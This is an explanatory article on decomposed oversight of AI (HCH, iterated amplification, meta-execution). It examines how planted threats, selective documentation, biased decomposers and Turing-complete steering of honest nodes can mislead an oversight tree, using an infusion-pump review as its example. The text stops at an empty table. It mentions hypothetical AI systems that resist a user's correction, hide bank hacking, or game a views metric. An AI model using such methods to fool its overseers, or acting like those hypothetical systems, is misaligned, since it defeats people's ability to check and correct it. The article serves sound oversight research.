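# Manipulation spread across many small questions in decomposed oversight

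## How a tree of small questions is meant to protect the judge

Decomposed oversight is a way of supervising AI systems whose work no single person can judge as a whole. The overseer splits a hard question into subquestions and keeps splitting them until each is small enough for one judge. The answers then combine, level by level, into an answer to the original question, called the *root answer*. The whole structure is an *oversight tree*, and each judge in it, human or model, is a *node*.

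Some designs also limit how much text each node can see (a *per-node input limit*), on the reasoning that a judge who reads very little is harder to manipulate. This limit may not prevent *distributed manipulation*, in which every node sees only harmless-looking material and the influence comes from the choice of questions, their wording, or the way several components act together.

### Why split a question at all

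When a task has no automatic score, developers usually train a model on human demonstrations or ratings. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) pointed to tasks "beyond human scale" for which both methods fail, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such a task, or take in enough of the material to judge someone else's attempt. If developers train on that person's ratings anyway, the model may learn to get high ratings by manipulating the rater.

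*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how this could go wrong when AI agents do safety research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly ones they are unlikely to catch. One of the main remedies the paper considers is breaking such research into parts that are easier to judge.

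Length is another reason to split a question. A question may come with a hundred-page design document, and a person can often see how to divide the question without reading the whole document. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes an example from 2021, when Wu and colleagues used a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise entire books. The model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so it summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries.

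Dividing a review into small checks can also make better use of a reviewer's limited attention. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, modelled a reviewer with a fixed amount of effort and worked out when a series of small checks meets error targets that one big check misses. In their example, which uses assumed figures for how demanding each task is, five small randomised checks of a matrix multiplication are enough, but redoing the multiplication with the same effort is not. However, every extra check gives a true claim another chance to be rejected by mistake and spreads the reviewer's effort more thinly.

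All of this depends on the pieces being easier to judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubted that they always are, because existing schemes assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each piece, while in research experts still disagree about some pieces.

### HCH and iterated amplification

The idealised form of the oversight tree is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may put subquestions to copies of the same person, who may consult further copies, without end. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described HCH as a massive tree of humans consulting each other. Nobody can build it, but it serves as a target for training. Its appeal is that every judgement in it comes from a person whom the designers have chosen and instructed. The hope is that the tree as a whole will therefore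 behave well, but Hubinger allowed that the people in it might still carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

*Iterated amplification* is a training scheme that aims at HCH in small steps. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), which makes M a better assistant, which makes Amp(M) better in turn. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the process would arrive at HCH. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, four processes run side by side:

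1. A human takes a question, poses a subquestion, reads the current model's answer, poses the next one, and after a fixed number of rounds writes an answer to the original question.
2. A second model learns to predict the human's moves: which subquestions to pose, and how to combine the replies.
3. This second model stands in for the human and, with copies of the main model as assistants, answers many more questions.
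4. The main model trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

In the last process, *distillation*, the main model learns to give directly the answers that previously took a group of copies to produce. At the start it answers at random and the human does all the work. Once it has learned the easy answers, it helps the human answer slightly harder questions, then learns those answers too. By the end it should approximate a very large team, and the developers discard the tree. By then, any influence that shaped the tree's answers has also entered the training data.

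Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path between two points in a network. The model learned them almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. A hard-coded program, rather than a human, split the problems, and it always did so correctly. The experiments therefore show that the scheme can work when problems are split correctly. They did not test whether people can split messy real questions, and they included no adversary.

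### Random failures and attacks

Judges go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. One is random failure, where a careful person or a model that normally answers well gives a bad answer by chance. A tree makes this problem worse. If ten nodes each fail 1% of the time, independently, and one bad answer is enough to spoil the root answer, then the root answer is bad with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

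The failure rate drops if three copies answer each question and the majority decides. A node then fails only when at least two of its copies fail, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. The ten-node tree fails about 0.3% of the time. Combining agents to make rare random failures rarer is called *reliability amplification*. It is harder in practice when questions have many acceptable answers, because the honest copies must first agree on one.

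In an attack, the input itself causes the failure. It might be an argument that persuades people whether or not its conclusion is true, or a threat that the reader will suffer unless they give a certain answer. For a model, it might be a strange phrase that makes it fail for reasons nobody foresaw. Ten copies of a model that read the same input will fail in the same way. Voting can even help the attacker. If an input makes a single judge fail nine times in ten, it makes a majority of three fail about 97 times in a hundred.

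Something similar happens with ordinary mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated, and collected about 350 answers from each model to each question. They divided each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varies between answers. The shared part accounted for a median of about 91% of the variance. Averaging removes only the varying part, so teams of thirty copies of a model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. By the paper's measure, thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges.

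No one was attacking these models, but an adversary who can choose the input would look for the inputs on which all copies err in the same direction.

Using different models instead of copies helps somewhat. In the same study, mixed teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of those models, though no mixture beat the most accurate model. But different models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, so better models will not necessarily be more independent judges.

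Protection against attacks therefore needs something other than repetition. The goal, called *security amplification*, is to combine agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. An oversight tree might achieve this by splitting a hostile input, such as a long and persuasive argument, among its nodes, in the hope that each piece is too simple to corrupt the node that reads it. The strictest version uses a *low-bandwidth overseer*, a node that may only receive inputs from a small set that people can check in advance.

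### A worked example: the infusion pump

A hospital might ask whether a new infusion pump, a device that feeds drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, is safe to install. The file on the pump runs to several thousand pages, and nobody on the staff will read all of it. The tree below has the same pattern as one that Christiano and colleagues sketched for comparing two transit system designs. The first subquestions in their tree concern usefulness, cost and risks.

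- Is the pump safe to install?
  - Do the test records show that it delivers the dose it should?
    - In test 31, what rate did the technician set, and what rate did the pump deliver?
    - The same question for each of the other 99 tests.
  - Do the incident reports show a pattern of harm?
    - Does report 112 describe a wrong dose?
    - If so, what cause does the report give?
  - Do the maker's maintenance claims hold up?
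    - How often does the manual call for a new battery?
    - How long did the battery last according to page 8 of the service log?

Each question belongs to one node. Each node at the bottom sees its question and a single page from the file. Nodes higher up see only subquestions and their answers, so even the top node never sees the file.

The *decomposer* is whatever chooses the subquestions. Here it is a language model, though it could be a hospital engineer or a fixed checklist. Christiano and colleagues expected that people might eventually delegate this job to the model too, once it was good enough.

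An *aggregation rule* turns the answers to subquestions into the answer to their parent. The test-records node, for example, reports a good result if the delivered rate lay within 5% of the set rate in at least 95 of the 100 tests. The top node answers "safe" only if all three branches report a good result. Setting such rules requires someone to judge how much risk is acceptable. A node can apply a rule perfectly even if the rule is too lax.

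### Where an adversary can sit

Suppose somebody wants the root answer to be "safe" whatever the truth is. There are three places from which to work:

- The author of the documents. The pump's maker wrote the manual and the test records. It has no part in running the tree and can influence it only through the text that the nodes read.
- The decomposer. It decides what the tree asks and in what words, and it need not falsify anything.
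- The answering component. It supplies the answers at the bottom. Where later questions depend on earlier answers, it also has some say in what comes next, a risk that Zhang and colleagues noted for a human who questions a language model.

The decomposer and the answering component are *untrusted components* if they may be working against the overseer. One model can do both jobs. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried this with human raters on 3,957 questions from tasks such as spotting deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI. Google's Gemini split each task into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. On one of the eight datasets it answered 96% of the subtasks, so the raters there were mostly reviewing its work.

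Panels of three unaided raters were right on 36.2% of the questions that Gemini, working alone, got wrong. When panels saw Gemini's subtasks and suggested answers, they were right on only 21.8% of those questions. Their accuracy over all questions rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, so an overseer who watched only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement. The comparison was observational, and Gemini was making honest mistakes, but a model trying to mislead the raters would also have been able to choose the subtasks and suggest the answers.

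### Single-node attacks and distributed manipulation

A *single-node attack* is an input that makes the one node reading it stop behaving cooperatively. In the pump example, the maker might slip a sentence into the service log warning that any reviewer who delays the pump will be held legally responsible for the resulting deaths. In response to the threat, the node that reads this page reports a longer battery life than the log shows. Because the harmful text is all in one place, an inspector could find it, and a tighter input limit might keep it out.

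*Distributed manipulation* is adversarial influence spread over many nodes, none of which sees anything that looks harmful. Suppose the pump doses accurately on mains power but drifts when its battery runs low. The decomposer asks for the set and delivered rates in all 100 tests, which the technicians ran on mains power. It asks what cause each incident report gives, and the reports, written by nurses who did not know about the fault, mention only handling errors. It asks how often the battery needs replacing, but never what happens to the dose as the battery drains. Every node answers truthfully, the aggregation rules work as designed, and the root answer is "safe". Running ten more copies at each node, or cutting each node's page to a single line, would produce the same answers.

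Both kinds of attack target the overseer's judgement. They differ from splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts so that a chatbot will answer it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes bank customers who used a similar splitting tactic, breaking up transactions to stay under a $10,000 reporting threshold.

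## The argument for limiting what each node can see

Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, also made the main case for limiting what each node may read in order to stop single-node attacks. He pictured a node as a person who answers *queries*, meaning anything someone can ask over a text channel. He calls a node *corrigible* if it is honest, volunteers useful information and follows the instructions of the person it serves. He argued that a group could answer hard queries without any member reading an attack.

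### The five premises

Suppose that a group can answer a complex query by splitting it into simpler ones, until it reaches basic queries that are too simple to split further. Let k₀ be the complexity of the basic queries and k_A the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. If k_A is greater than k₀, every basic query is safe to read. Any query as complex as an attack is more complex than a basic query, so the group can split it before anyone has to read it whole. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on one person.

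Christiano hoped to repeat the step, building groups out of groups, until the simplest attack became too complex for anyone to find. For this to work, five things must be true:

1. There is a procedure for splitting queries that never requires one node to read the whole.
2. There is a suitable measure of complexity.
3. The procedure splits every query above the basic level into strictly simpler ones.
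4. Every basic query is safe for the person who reads it.
5. A group behaves well as long as each of its members does.

The first four premises imply that no node ever reads an attack, but any conclusion about the answer the nodes produce together depends on the last premise.

### Measuring complexity

To define complexity, Christiano imagined someone asking him to pick a query at random. He might type random characters, ask about an event in his life, or flip coins to narrow down the space of all possible questions. For the argument, the most important method is one that he supposed he would use half the time: pick a random query, imagine answering it, and take one of the subquestions that come up. The whole process gives each query Q some probability, µ(Q), and the complexity of the query is

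k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits, so a query that comes up once in a thousand tries has about 10 bits and one that comes up once in a million has about 20. Length matters only indirectly, since a long but common query can be simpler than a short, peculiar one. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

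By this measure, a subquestion is simpler than its parent if the random process is more likely to produce it. "When did this event happen?" might come up in working out whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Every possible parent is another route to the same subquestion. If each parent has N subquestions, then

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N,

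where Q′ is the subquestion and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are its possible parents. The 2 is there because the process uses this method only half the time.

In Christiano's example each parent has 16 subquestions, so the divisor is 32. If there are 64 possible parents, all equally likely, the subquestion is at least twice as probable as any one of them, and so at least one bit simpler. With 32 parents, the bound guarantees only that the subquestion is at least as probable as its parent. With 8, it guarantees just a quarter of the parent's probability, so the subquestion could be two bits more complex than its parent. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about its parent. Someone who sees only the subquestion should have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which parent it came from.

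In the infusion pump example, the condition allows "What rate did the technician set in test 31?" because that question could come up in reviews of many devices. It excludes a subquestion that repeats the maker's whole case for the battery, which would fit only a review of this pump and would pass that case almost intact to the nodes below. But the condition doesn't limit which of the allowed questions the decomposer picks, and every question in the misleading pump review was general enough to be allowed.

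### Testing the basic queries

People could partly test the premise that basic queries are safe. Christiano imagined an overseer such as a thoughtful AI researcher, briefed on every problem anyone could think of. Testers would try to write queries that made this person misbehave. He estimated that one tester, writing a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten would produce 2 million. He guessed that testers looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times more often than random sampling would. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries, a range that includes his target of 100 million.

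Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he did not know where in between attacks would start. These were intuitions about what a search would find. Even a search that found nothing would leave some doubt, because an attack that comes up on average once in 10⁸ random draws has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10⁸ draws. Testing 10³⁰ queries is infeasible, since ten testers who together got through 2 billion a year would need 5 × 10²⁰ years.

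A limit on the complexity of queries also limits how many different queries a node can receive. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 10⁸ different queries can each have a probability of at least 1 in 10⁸. A node that only accepts queries of up to about 27 bits can therefore receive at most about 10⁸ different ones.

### The low-bandwidth overseer

William Saunders, a researcher who wrote several explanations of Christiano's scheme, treated the two figures as sizes for the set of inputs that a low-bandwidth overseer may receive. The limit covers everything the node reads, including the answers that come back from its subquestions. The node may pass other information along without looking at it. Saunders converted the two sizes into more familiar units:

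| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word inputs if the words can appear in any order. Inputs in typical English can be longer because most combinations of words never occur in it. A page of text is too long in either case. In the pump example, each node at the bottom read a full page, but under the stricter limit it would see about ten words.

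Because the set of inputs is finite, the designers could show a person every input in advance, record the responses in a lookup table, and then replace the person with the table. At the testers' pace of 200,000 queries a year, filling in 10⁸ entries would take about 500 person-years. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a vast network of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

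A more practical version would give the person a manual, written by safety researchers, on how to split questions. The person following it would be a compressed form of a table too large to write out. In either version, safety depends mainly on the people who prepared the table or the manual. This removes some of the original appeal of HCH, in which the designers trust the judgement of a person they chose. According to Saunders, people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would then learn from that.

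The alternative is a high-bandwidth overseer, who has 15 minutes to a day for each task and may read whatever fits in that time. Saunders thought developers could build some version of this immediately. But a corrupted node can pass the attack on to others, and the risk that some node becomes corrupted grows with the size of the tree. Under the stricter limit, a corrupted node can show other nodes only inputs that the designers have already checked.

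### Meta-execution

A node that sees ten words at a time needs some way of working on a file of several thousand pages. Christiano's proposal, *meta-execution*, gives it pointers in place of the material itself. A message consists of a little text along with pointers to other messages or to other nodes, and a tree of messages can represent something of any size. One message might be "sort the list [purple]", where [purple] points to the list. The node that receives it has four possible actions:

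- follow a pointer and look at another message
- create a new node
- send a message to a node and read the reply
- write a reply and stop

To sort the list, the node can send pairs of pointers to other nodes and ask which element is larger. It then replies with a pointer to a new, sorted list. The original list is unchanged, because nodes can only create messages, not edit them. Looking at or sending a message uses one unit of a fixed budget, which might be a billion units for the whole task. A node that asks for help has to hand over part of its budget.

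In the pump example, the maker hid a threat on one page of the service log. Under meta-execution, the node responsible for that page would receive something like "the page with sentences [s]". It might ask another node whether the third sentence gives a battery life. That node would receive "the sentence with words [w]" and question further nodes, each of which had seen a single word. The threat would still be in the file, but no node would read it as a sentence.

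Christiano used a similar example, a phrase that makes a model fail whenever the model sees or thinks of it. An attacker can easily put the phrase into a document, but under meta-execution the attacker would have to steer the nodes into reassembling it. Christiano expected this to be much harder, particularly if the nodes behaved somewhat randomly. Taking every document apart word by word would be very slow, so he suggested doing it in stages. One round of amplification could split a message into sentences, and another could split those into words.

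Christiano's largest question was whether nodes could do useful work this way at all and remain cooperative. Even if they could, he expected it to be hard to tell whether attacks had become more difficult. Critics also pointed out that a network flexible enough to answer general questions could probably run any program that a hostile text describes. In a note he later added to the proposal, Christiano still considered the basic approach plausible, but wrote that meta-execution could not work on its own.

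### Whether a group of well-behaved nodes behaves well

Even if the splitting succeeds and no node ever reads an attack, the group might still misbehave. The argument assumes that it won't, and Christiano called this assumption an important open question.

In his example, a node asks, "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks another node, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions seem reasonable, and both nodes answer honestly. But the description is approximate, and the node that answers the second question looks for whatever behavior scores best on it. If the user tried to correct the system, the score might fall, so the best-scoring plan could include stopping the user from doing so.

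Christiano later suggested a safer way to put the second question: given that this is the best guess about the user's values, what should the system do? This wording makes clear that the guess may be wrong, so the node can answer that the system should check with the user. Good sense alone would not lead every node to prefer one wording over the other. Christiano thought the people in the tree would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and that this would require progress in theory.

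*Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a guide that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives a more everyday example. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of nodes proposes increasing the number of views. Another group takes on this subgoal without knowing its purpose, and raises the number by counting every view three times. According to the guide, nobody yet knows how to make a group more capable without introducing this kind of behaviour.

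Long chains of delegation raise a similar problem. After a hundred steps, the last node may be working towards a badly distorted version of what the user cares about. The FAQ proposes training every node to be extremely cautious and to ask whenever it is unsure what the overseer would approve of. Christiano hoped that this caution would reinforce itself, since a cautious node would also try to find out how it might be going wrong. He accepted that he might be wrong about this, and said that he would then be far more pessimistic about the whole scheme.

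Caution would help in the YouTube example, where the second group could ask why anyone wants more views. It helps less when a node has no reason to doubt, as in the misleading pump review. Each question there was clear and its answer was on the page, so nothing would have prompted a node to ask how the battery affects the dose.

Christiano also worried about groups of nodes. As nodes pass ideas and habits to one another, the ideas and habits that spread best survive, and some might become goal-seeking processes in their own right. He expected that applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups could probably deal with this, but said the tools for analysing the problem did not yet exist.

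### Keeping nodes safe and getting the answer right

A designer may want an oversight tree to keep every node uncorrupted or to produce the right root answer, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. The threat in the service log might corrupt one node, but the root answer could still be right because other pages reveal the problem. In the misleading review, no node was corrupted, yet the root answer was wrong. Limiting each node's input directly helps keep nodes uncorrupted, but it helps the root answer only where corrupted nodes would have caused the mistake.

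The two goals also differ greatly in scale. A choice among 10⁸ possible inputs carries about 27 bits of information, so a tree of 1,000 such nodes can take in up to 27,000 bits. At Saunders's rate of ten words per node, that is about 10,000 words, enough for a long, detailed argument.

The true figure is lower because inputs overlap. For instance, a subquestion repeats part of its parent, and two nodes may read the same line. Still, the number of combinations grows quickly. Four nodes can receive up to 10³² combinations of inputs, more than the 10³⁰ that worried Christiano for a single person. The danger is different, since nobody reads the four inputs together. But testers who clear all 10⁸ inputs one at a time have tested none of the combinations, and 1,000 nodes could have as many as 10⁸⁰⁰⁰.

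A stricter limit would not solve this, because the tree still has to read enough of the file to judge the pump. If each node reads half as much, the tree needs about twice as many nodes, and the total amount read stays roughly the same. An adversary also doesn't need to control much of it. In the misleading review, leaving out one line of questioning was enough.

### What judges lose when they see only small pieces

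Wei Dai, a computer scientist who debated the scheme with Christiano at length, argued that the limit would also make nodes worse at helping people. The argument builds on Dai's earlier example about translation. Someone fluent in French and English can translate a sentence on reading it, but cannot explain most of the knowledge they use to do so. If a tree splits the sentence so that no node sees the whole, much of that knowledge goes unused.

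Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to keep splitting tasks, using an "impoverished overseer" that could respond only to the billion most common queries. After enough rounds of splitting, the overseer might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hoped that a large group of such overseers could still learn to use outside sources well, including human experts.

Dai replied that people's knowledge of how to be helpful is probably just as hard to put into words. Helping someone involves working out what an ambiguous request means, forming a picture of who is asking, and weighing the request against what the asker would want. Nodes that see only fragments would take requests too literally, often without noticing a second meaning. If a user asked such a system to make some money, it might hack into a bank because it had not understood that the user would think this wrong.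 Learning from outside experts would bring back the original problem, because showing them large pieces of text risks corrupting them, and small pieces do not draw out everything they know.

Christiano called this a reasonable objection but not a decisive one. He thought that a system that hacks a bank by mistake is incompetent, and that developers could probably avoid such errors. He was more concerned with ruling out a system that hides the hacking because it knows the user would otherwise correct it. The nodes therefore need to stay cooperative as the tree grows, but they do not need to understand users well at the start. The tree can learn to spot ambiguities along the way. Saunders added that the limit applies only while a node is working. Before that, the designers can spend as long as they like training people, writing the manual and testing both against difficult queries.

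Christiano also sketched how a tree might translate a sentence. Some nodes would list the possible meanings of each phrase, others would judge which combinations made sense, and others would compare the results with a database of real sentences. He had tried splitting many tasks this way and found it hard to get stuck, though the trees soon became enormous.

His reply deals mainly with whether nodes will try to help. A fully cooperative node can still take each question so literally that an adversary can exploit it. Saunders recognised a related problem, which is that limiting what each node sees may make it harder for the tree as a whole to detect and avoid harmful inputs. For example, an engineer who read the records of all 100 pump tests might notice that every test was run on mains power, but a node that sees ten words about test 31 could not.

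## How text from outside can steer which questions get asked

In the misleading pump review, the decomposer chose the wrong questions. The pump's maker doesn't control the decomposer. But because each answer helps determine the next question, the maker can still influence which questions the tree includes, even if the decomposer and every node are honest.

In the pump tree, the decomposer asks whether report 112 describes a wrong dose, and asks about the cause only if the answer is yes. Anyone who can change the first answer can therefore prevent the second question from being asked. Earlier answers can also affect later questions in Christiano and colleagues' training scheme, because the human reads the reply to one subquestion before asking the next.

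A few answers can have a large effect on which questions get asked. Suppose each answer leaves the decomposer with four sensible follow-up questions, and the answer's wording determines which one it picks. Ten answers then select one of about a million (4¹⁰) lines of inquiry. Every question in every line might be simple enough to pass the per-node input limit.

A fixed checklist would avoid the problem, because its questions don't depend on the answers. But it would include no follow-up questions about anything its author had not expected.

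### One entry in the manual

Suppose the pump shows "code 7" whenever it delivers less than the set rate. A kink in the line to the patient or a low battery can cause this. In one incident report, a nurse wrote that a patient received too little of a drug and that the screen showed code 7. To find the cause, the decomposer generates the question "What response does the manual give for code 7?" The table compares what might happen next if the maker wrote a full entry or a selective one.

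| | Full entry | Selective entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the manual | Code 7: check battery and line. | Code 7: check line for kinks. |
| Next question | Was the pump running on its battery? | Had the nurse checked the line? |
| Answer | Yes | The report mentions no check |
| Question after that | How many other code 7 reports involve battery power? | Had the nurse completed the pump training? |
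| Answer | 9 of 11 | No |
| Conclusion of this branch | Possible battery fault | Handling error |

The selective entry is true and reasonable advice. The node that looks it up reads six words and reports them accurately. A careful engineer might ask both follow-up questions after reading the same words. But nobody asks about the battery, so the fault stays hidden.

An inspector looking for attacks would have reason to remove the threat in the service log, but not this entry. The decomposer might handle the entry more carefully if told that the maker wrote it, which is one reason to track where text comes from.

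### Langlois's objection

The manual entry changed only two questions, but Eric Langlois argued that suitable text could make a tree carry out whatever computation the attacker wants. He was responding to *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018), in which Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Christiano awarded Langlois $3,000 for an "intuition pump" suggesting that security amplification is harder than people might think. The largest share, $5,000, went to Dai for arguing that nodes may not learn to be helpful from small pieces.

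Langlois drew on the idea of Turing completeness from computer science. A *Turing machine* is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. With enough time and tape, it can run any program that an ordinary computer can. A system is *Turing complete* if it can imitate every such machine, and engineers often build Turing-complete systems by accident. One of Langlois's examples is "mov", a processor instruction that copies data from one place to another. Programmers have shown that this instruction alone can carry out any computation.

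Meta-execution is also Turing complete, as far as Langlois could tell. One pointer could lead to the contents of the tape and another to the current position. At each step, a node would look at one symbol, apply one rule and create a message containing the updated tape. It might receive "rule 3, symbol 1" and reply "write 0, move right". Such a node stays well within a limit of ten words and learns nothing about what the program does.

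The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. Because meta-execution is Turing complete, it is possible to build a tree that runs any program described in its input.
2. A particular tree may be unable to do this. For instance, it might only sort lists.
3. But systems tend to become Turing complete very easily, even when nobody intends it.
4. A tree flexible enough to answer general questions is therefore probably Turing complete too.
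5. Some input would then make it run a program of the attacker's choice and return the result, without corrupting any node.

Running whatever program a text describes is rarely the right response to that text. Langlois did not expect a cap on the tree's resources to help. A harmful program may be short, and the budget in Christiano's proposal could be as large as a billion units.

Langlois found the comparison to *return-oriented programming* particularly interesting. In this kind of attack, the attacker cannot add code to a program but gains some control over the order in which its existing pieces run. By chaining short pieces, each with a legitimate purpose, the attacker can often make the program perform any computation. In an oversight tree, the honest nodes would be the existing pieces, and the hostile text would influence which ones run and in what order.

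The analogy is limited because someone who writes a document has much less control than someone who attacks a program. A piece of code does the same thing every time it runs, and the attacker usually exploits a bug that gives precise control over the order in which the pieces run. Honest nodes have to interpret the document, and any of them might ask something the writer did not expect. The analogy shows that harmless parts can combine into a harmful whole, but it gives little idea of how easily a document could make this happen.

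### Noticing a pattern across many nodes

Saunders's point that a tight limit can make harmful inputs harder to detect added to an objection from Langlois. Langlois argued that designers might have to accept that their tree is Turing complete and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find or seldom work. In that case, any security the limit added at each node would be lost in the tree as a whole.

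A node that is given only the code 7 entry, for instance, cannot compare it with the incident reports. Similarly, a programmer might recognise what a Turing machine was computing after watching a thousand steps, but each node is given only one.

A tree could assign some nodes to look for suspicious combinations of pieces, but there would be a great many to check. If a page has 500 words and each node reads ten, the page becomes 50 pieces, which form 1,225 pairs. A file of 3,000 such pages has 150,000 pieces and about 11 billion pairs, and some patterns appear only when three or more pieces are combined. The tree would need good guesses about where to look, and the hostile text might influence those guesses too.

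A looser limit would make patterns easier to notice but would also let in more of the single-node attacks the limit is meant to stop.

### Short messages that invite more questions

David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, considered the related danger of questions that would make a person in HCH give up their original goals. Books have converted many people to new ideologies, but Udell thought it would be much harder to do this in 280 characters, the length of a tweet, although he did not rule it out. He therefore suggested limiting how much information nodes can pass to one another.

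Udell was mainly worried about nodes that turn against the tree, but one reader's reply also applies when every node stays honest. The reader pointed out that the first 280 characters only need to push the parent into asking questions that continue the manipulation. The reader still thought it would be difficult to change someone's worldview in such small pieces, but was much less sure that it was implausible.

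Twenty messages of 280 characters contain about 900 words, roughly the length of a newspaper opinion column. If the limit applies to each message separately, a parent that keeps asking questions will eventually read the whole column. The stricter limit on low-bandwidth overseers also counts the answers, so no node would see enough to be persuaded. But a parent could still pass each follow-up question to a new node, so the text could keep steering the inquiry without persuading any single node.

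Udell also proposed a rulebook for the people in the tree. One rule would forbid them to run open-ended searches through all possible computations, because such a search might produce manipulative text that no human would have thought of. Another reader asked what would happen if an adversary outside the tree ran the search instead. The adversary could look for a message that seems innocuous but makes some part of the tree generate an adversarial question when processing it. A filter on incoming documents would not catch the harmful question, because that question would not exist until the tree produced it.

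Udell replied that he had not assumed any AI-assisted adversaries with access to HCH. He expected it to withstand only the inputs it might come across in its own research. This is reasonable for a closed research group that chooses what it reads, but it doesn't fit the hospital, which has to rely on documents from a company that wants to sell the pump. Udell compared finding a persuasive book by chance in a library with reading books that an adversary recommends, and thought the adversary was much more likely to succeed.

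Another participant doubted that adversarial inputs were the best model of how HCH might fail. Such inputs are almost impossible to eliminate, but they probably won't turn up unless a powerful adversary searches for them. The participant was more concerned about self-sustaining patterns of thought, which people tend to return to after drifting slightly away. These would probably look like exaggerated forms of ordinary human behaviour, and they could arise without any adversary. Udell agreed, provided that the tree did not itself create adversaries.

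Self-sustaining patterns could also make an outside adversary's job easier. In the pump review, a question about the nurse's handling leads to an answer about handling, which suggests further questions about training and supervision. The maker only has to start the inquiry in that direction, and ordinary habits of investigation may produce the later questions.

### How hard such inputs are to find

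Even if Langlois was right that harmful inputs exist, they might be very hard to find. Christiano aimed only to make finding them that hard, and he hoped each round of amplification would multiply the difficulty. Suppose an attacker now needs an hour to find an attack, and each round makes the search take ten times longer. After six rounds, the search would take a million hours, or about 114 years.

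The objection also doesn't show that a tree that runs a program will obey it. A tree can work out what a program in a document would output and report the result as a fact about the document, just as a person can read a forged letter without believing it. The danger arises when the output becomes the tree's own answer or decides what the tree does next, and Turing completeness alone does not let an attacker cause either.

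In a related discussion, one commenter suggested instructing the people in HCH not to run arbitrary Turing machines. A group of people who followed this instruction would have a strong claim to be trustworthy. Another commenter replied that human society is also just a group of people, yet it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. The instruction might also fail against an attack like return-oriented programming, where people could not recognise the program and refuse to run it because no single piece of the system contains it.

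There are also reasons to doubt that the difficulty would keep multiplying. Christiano acknowledged that his method removes only weaknesses that come from the overseer. Training a model to imitate the tree can introduce others. One critic compared meta-execution to programming, because whoever divides a task into subtasks can make mistakes that may leave openings for an attacker. In the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano wrote that he had lowered his goals for security amplification because of an earlier criticism, but he still believed that the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

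An attacker who can see which questions the tree asks, for example by running a copy of it, can need far fewer tries to find an attack that works. Suppose the attack has to steer ten questions in a row, and for each question the attacker has 16 possible wordings, only one of which works. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded might have to try all 16¹⁰ combinations, about a trillion. An attacker who can see the questions can solve each step before moving on to the next, which takes at most 160 tries.

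Unpredictable nodes make long attacks less reliable. If each step of a ten-step attack works 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds only about 2.8% of the time. This is a serious obstacle for anyone trying to make a tree run a complicated program. It matters much less to the pump's maker, who needs to change only two questions and would succeed 49% of the time.

The maker writes much of the file, so it can also try more than once. If it planted 100 independent ten-step attacks, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. The other attempts would leave traces that might expose the maker, but only if some part of the tree read enough of the file to connect them.

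## How the choice of subquestions can decide the answer

The pump's maker could influence the tree only through the text it supplied. A hostile or biased decomposer writes the questions, so it can influence the root answer even when every document is accurate and every judge is honest.

### Two ways to ask about one pump

Suppose the hospital counts a pump as safe if it doses accurately and its alarm works. To guard against random mistakes, three people answer each question and the majority decides. They have seen the same evidence and reached different views:

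| | Doses accurately? | Alarm works? | Safe to install? |
|---|---|---|---|
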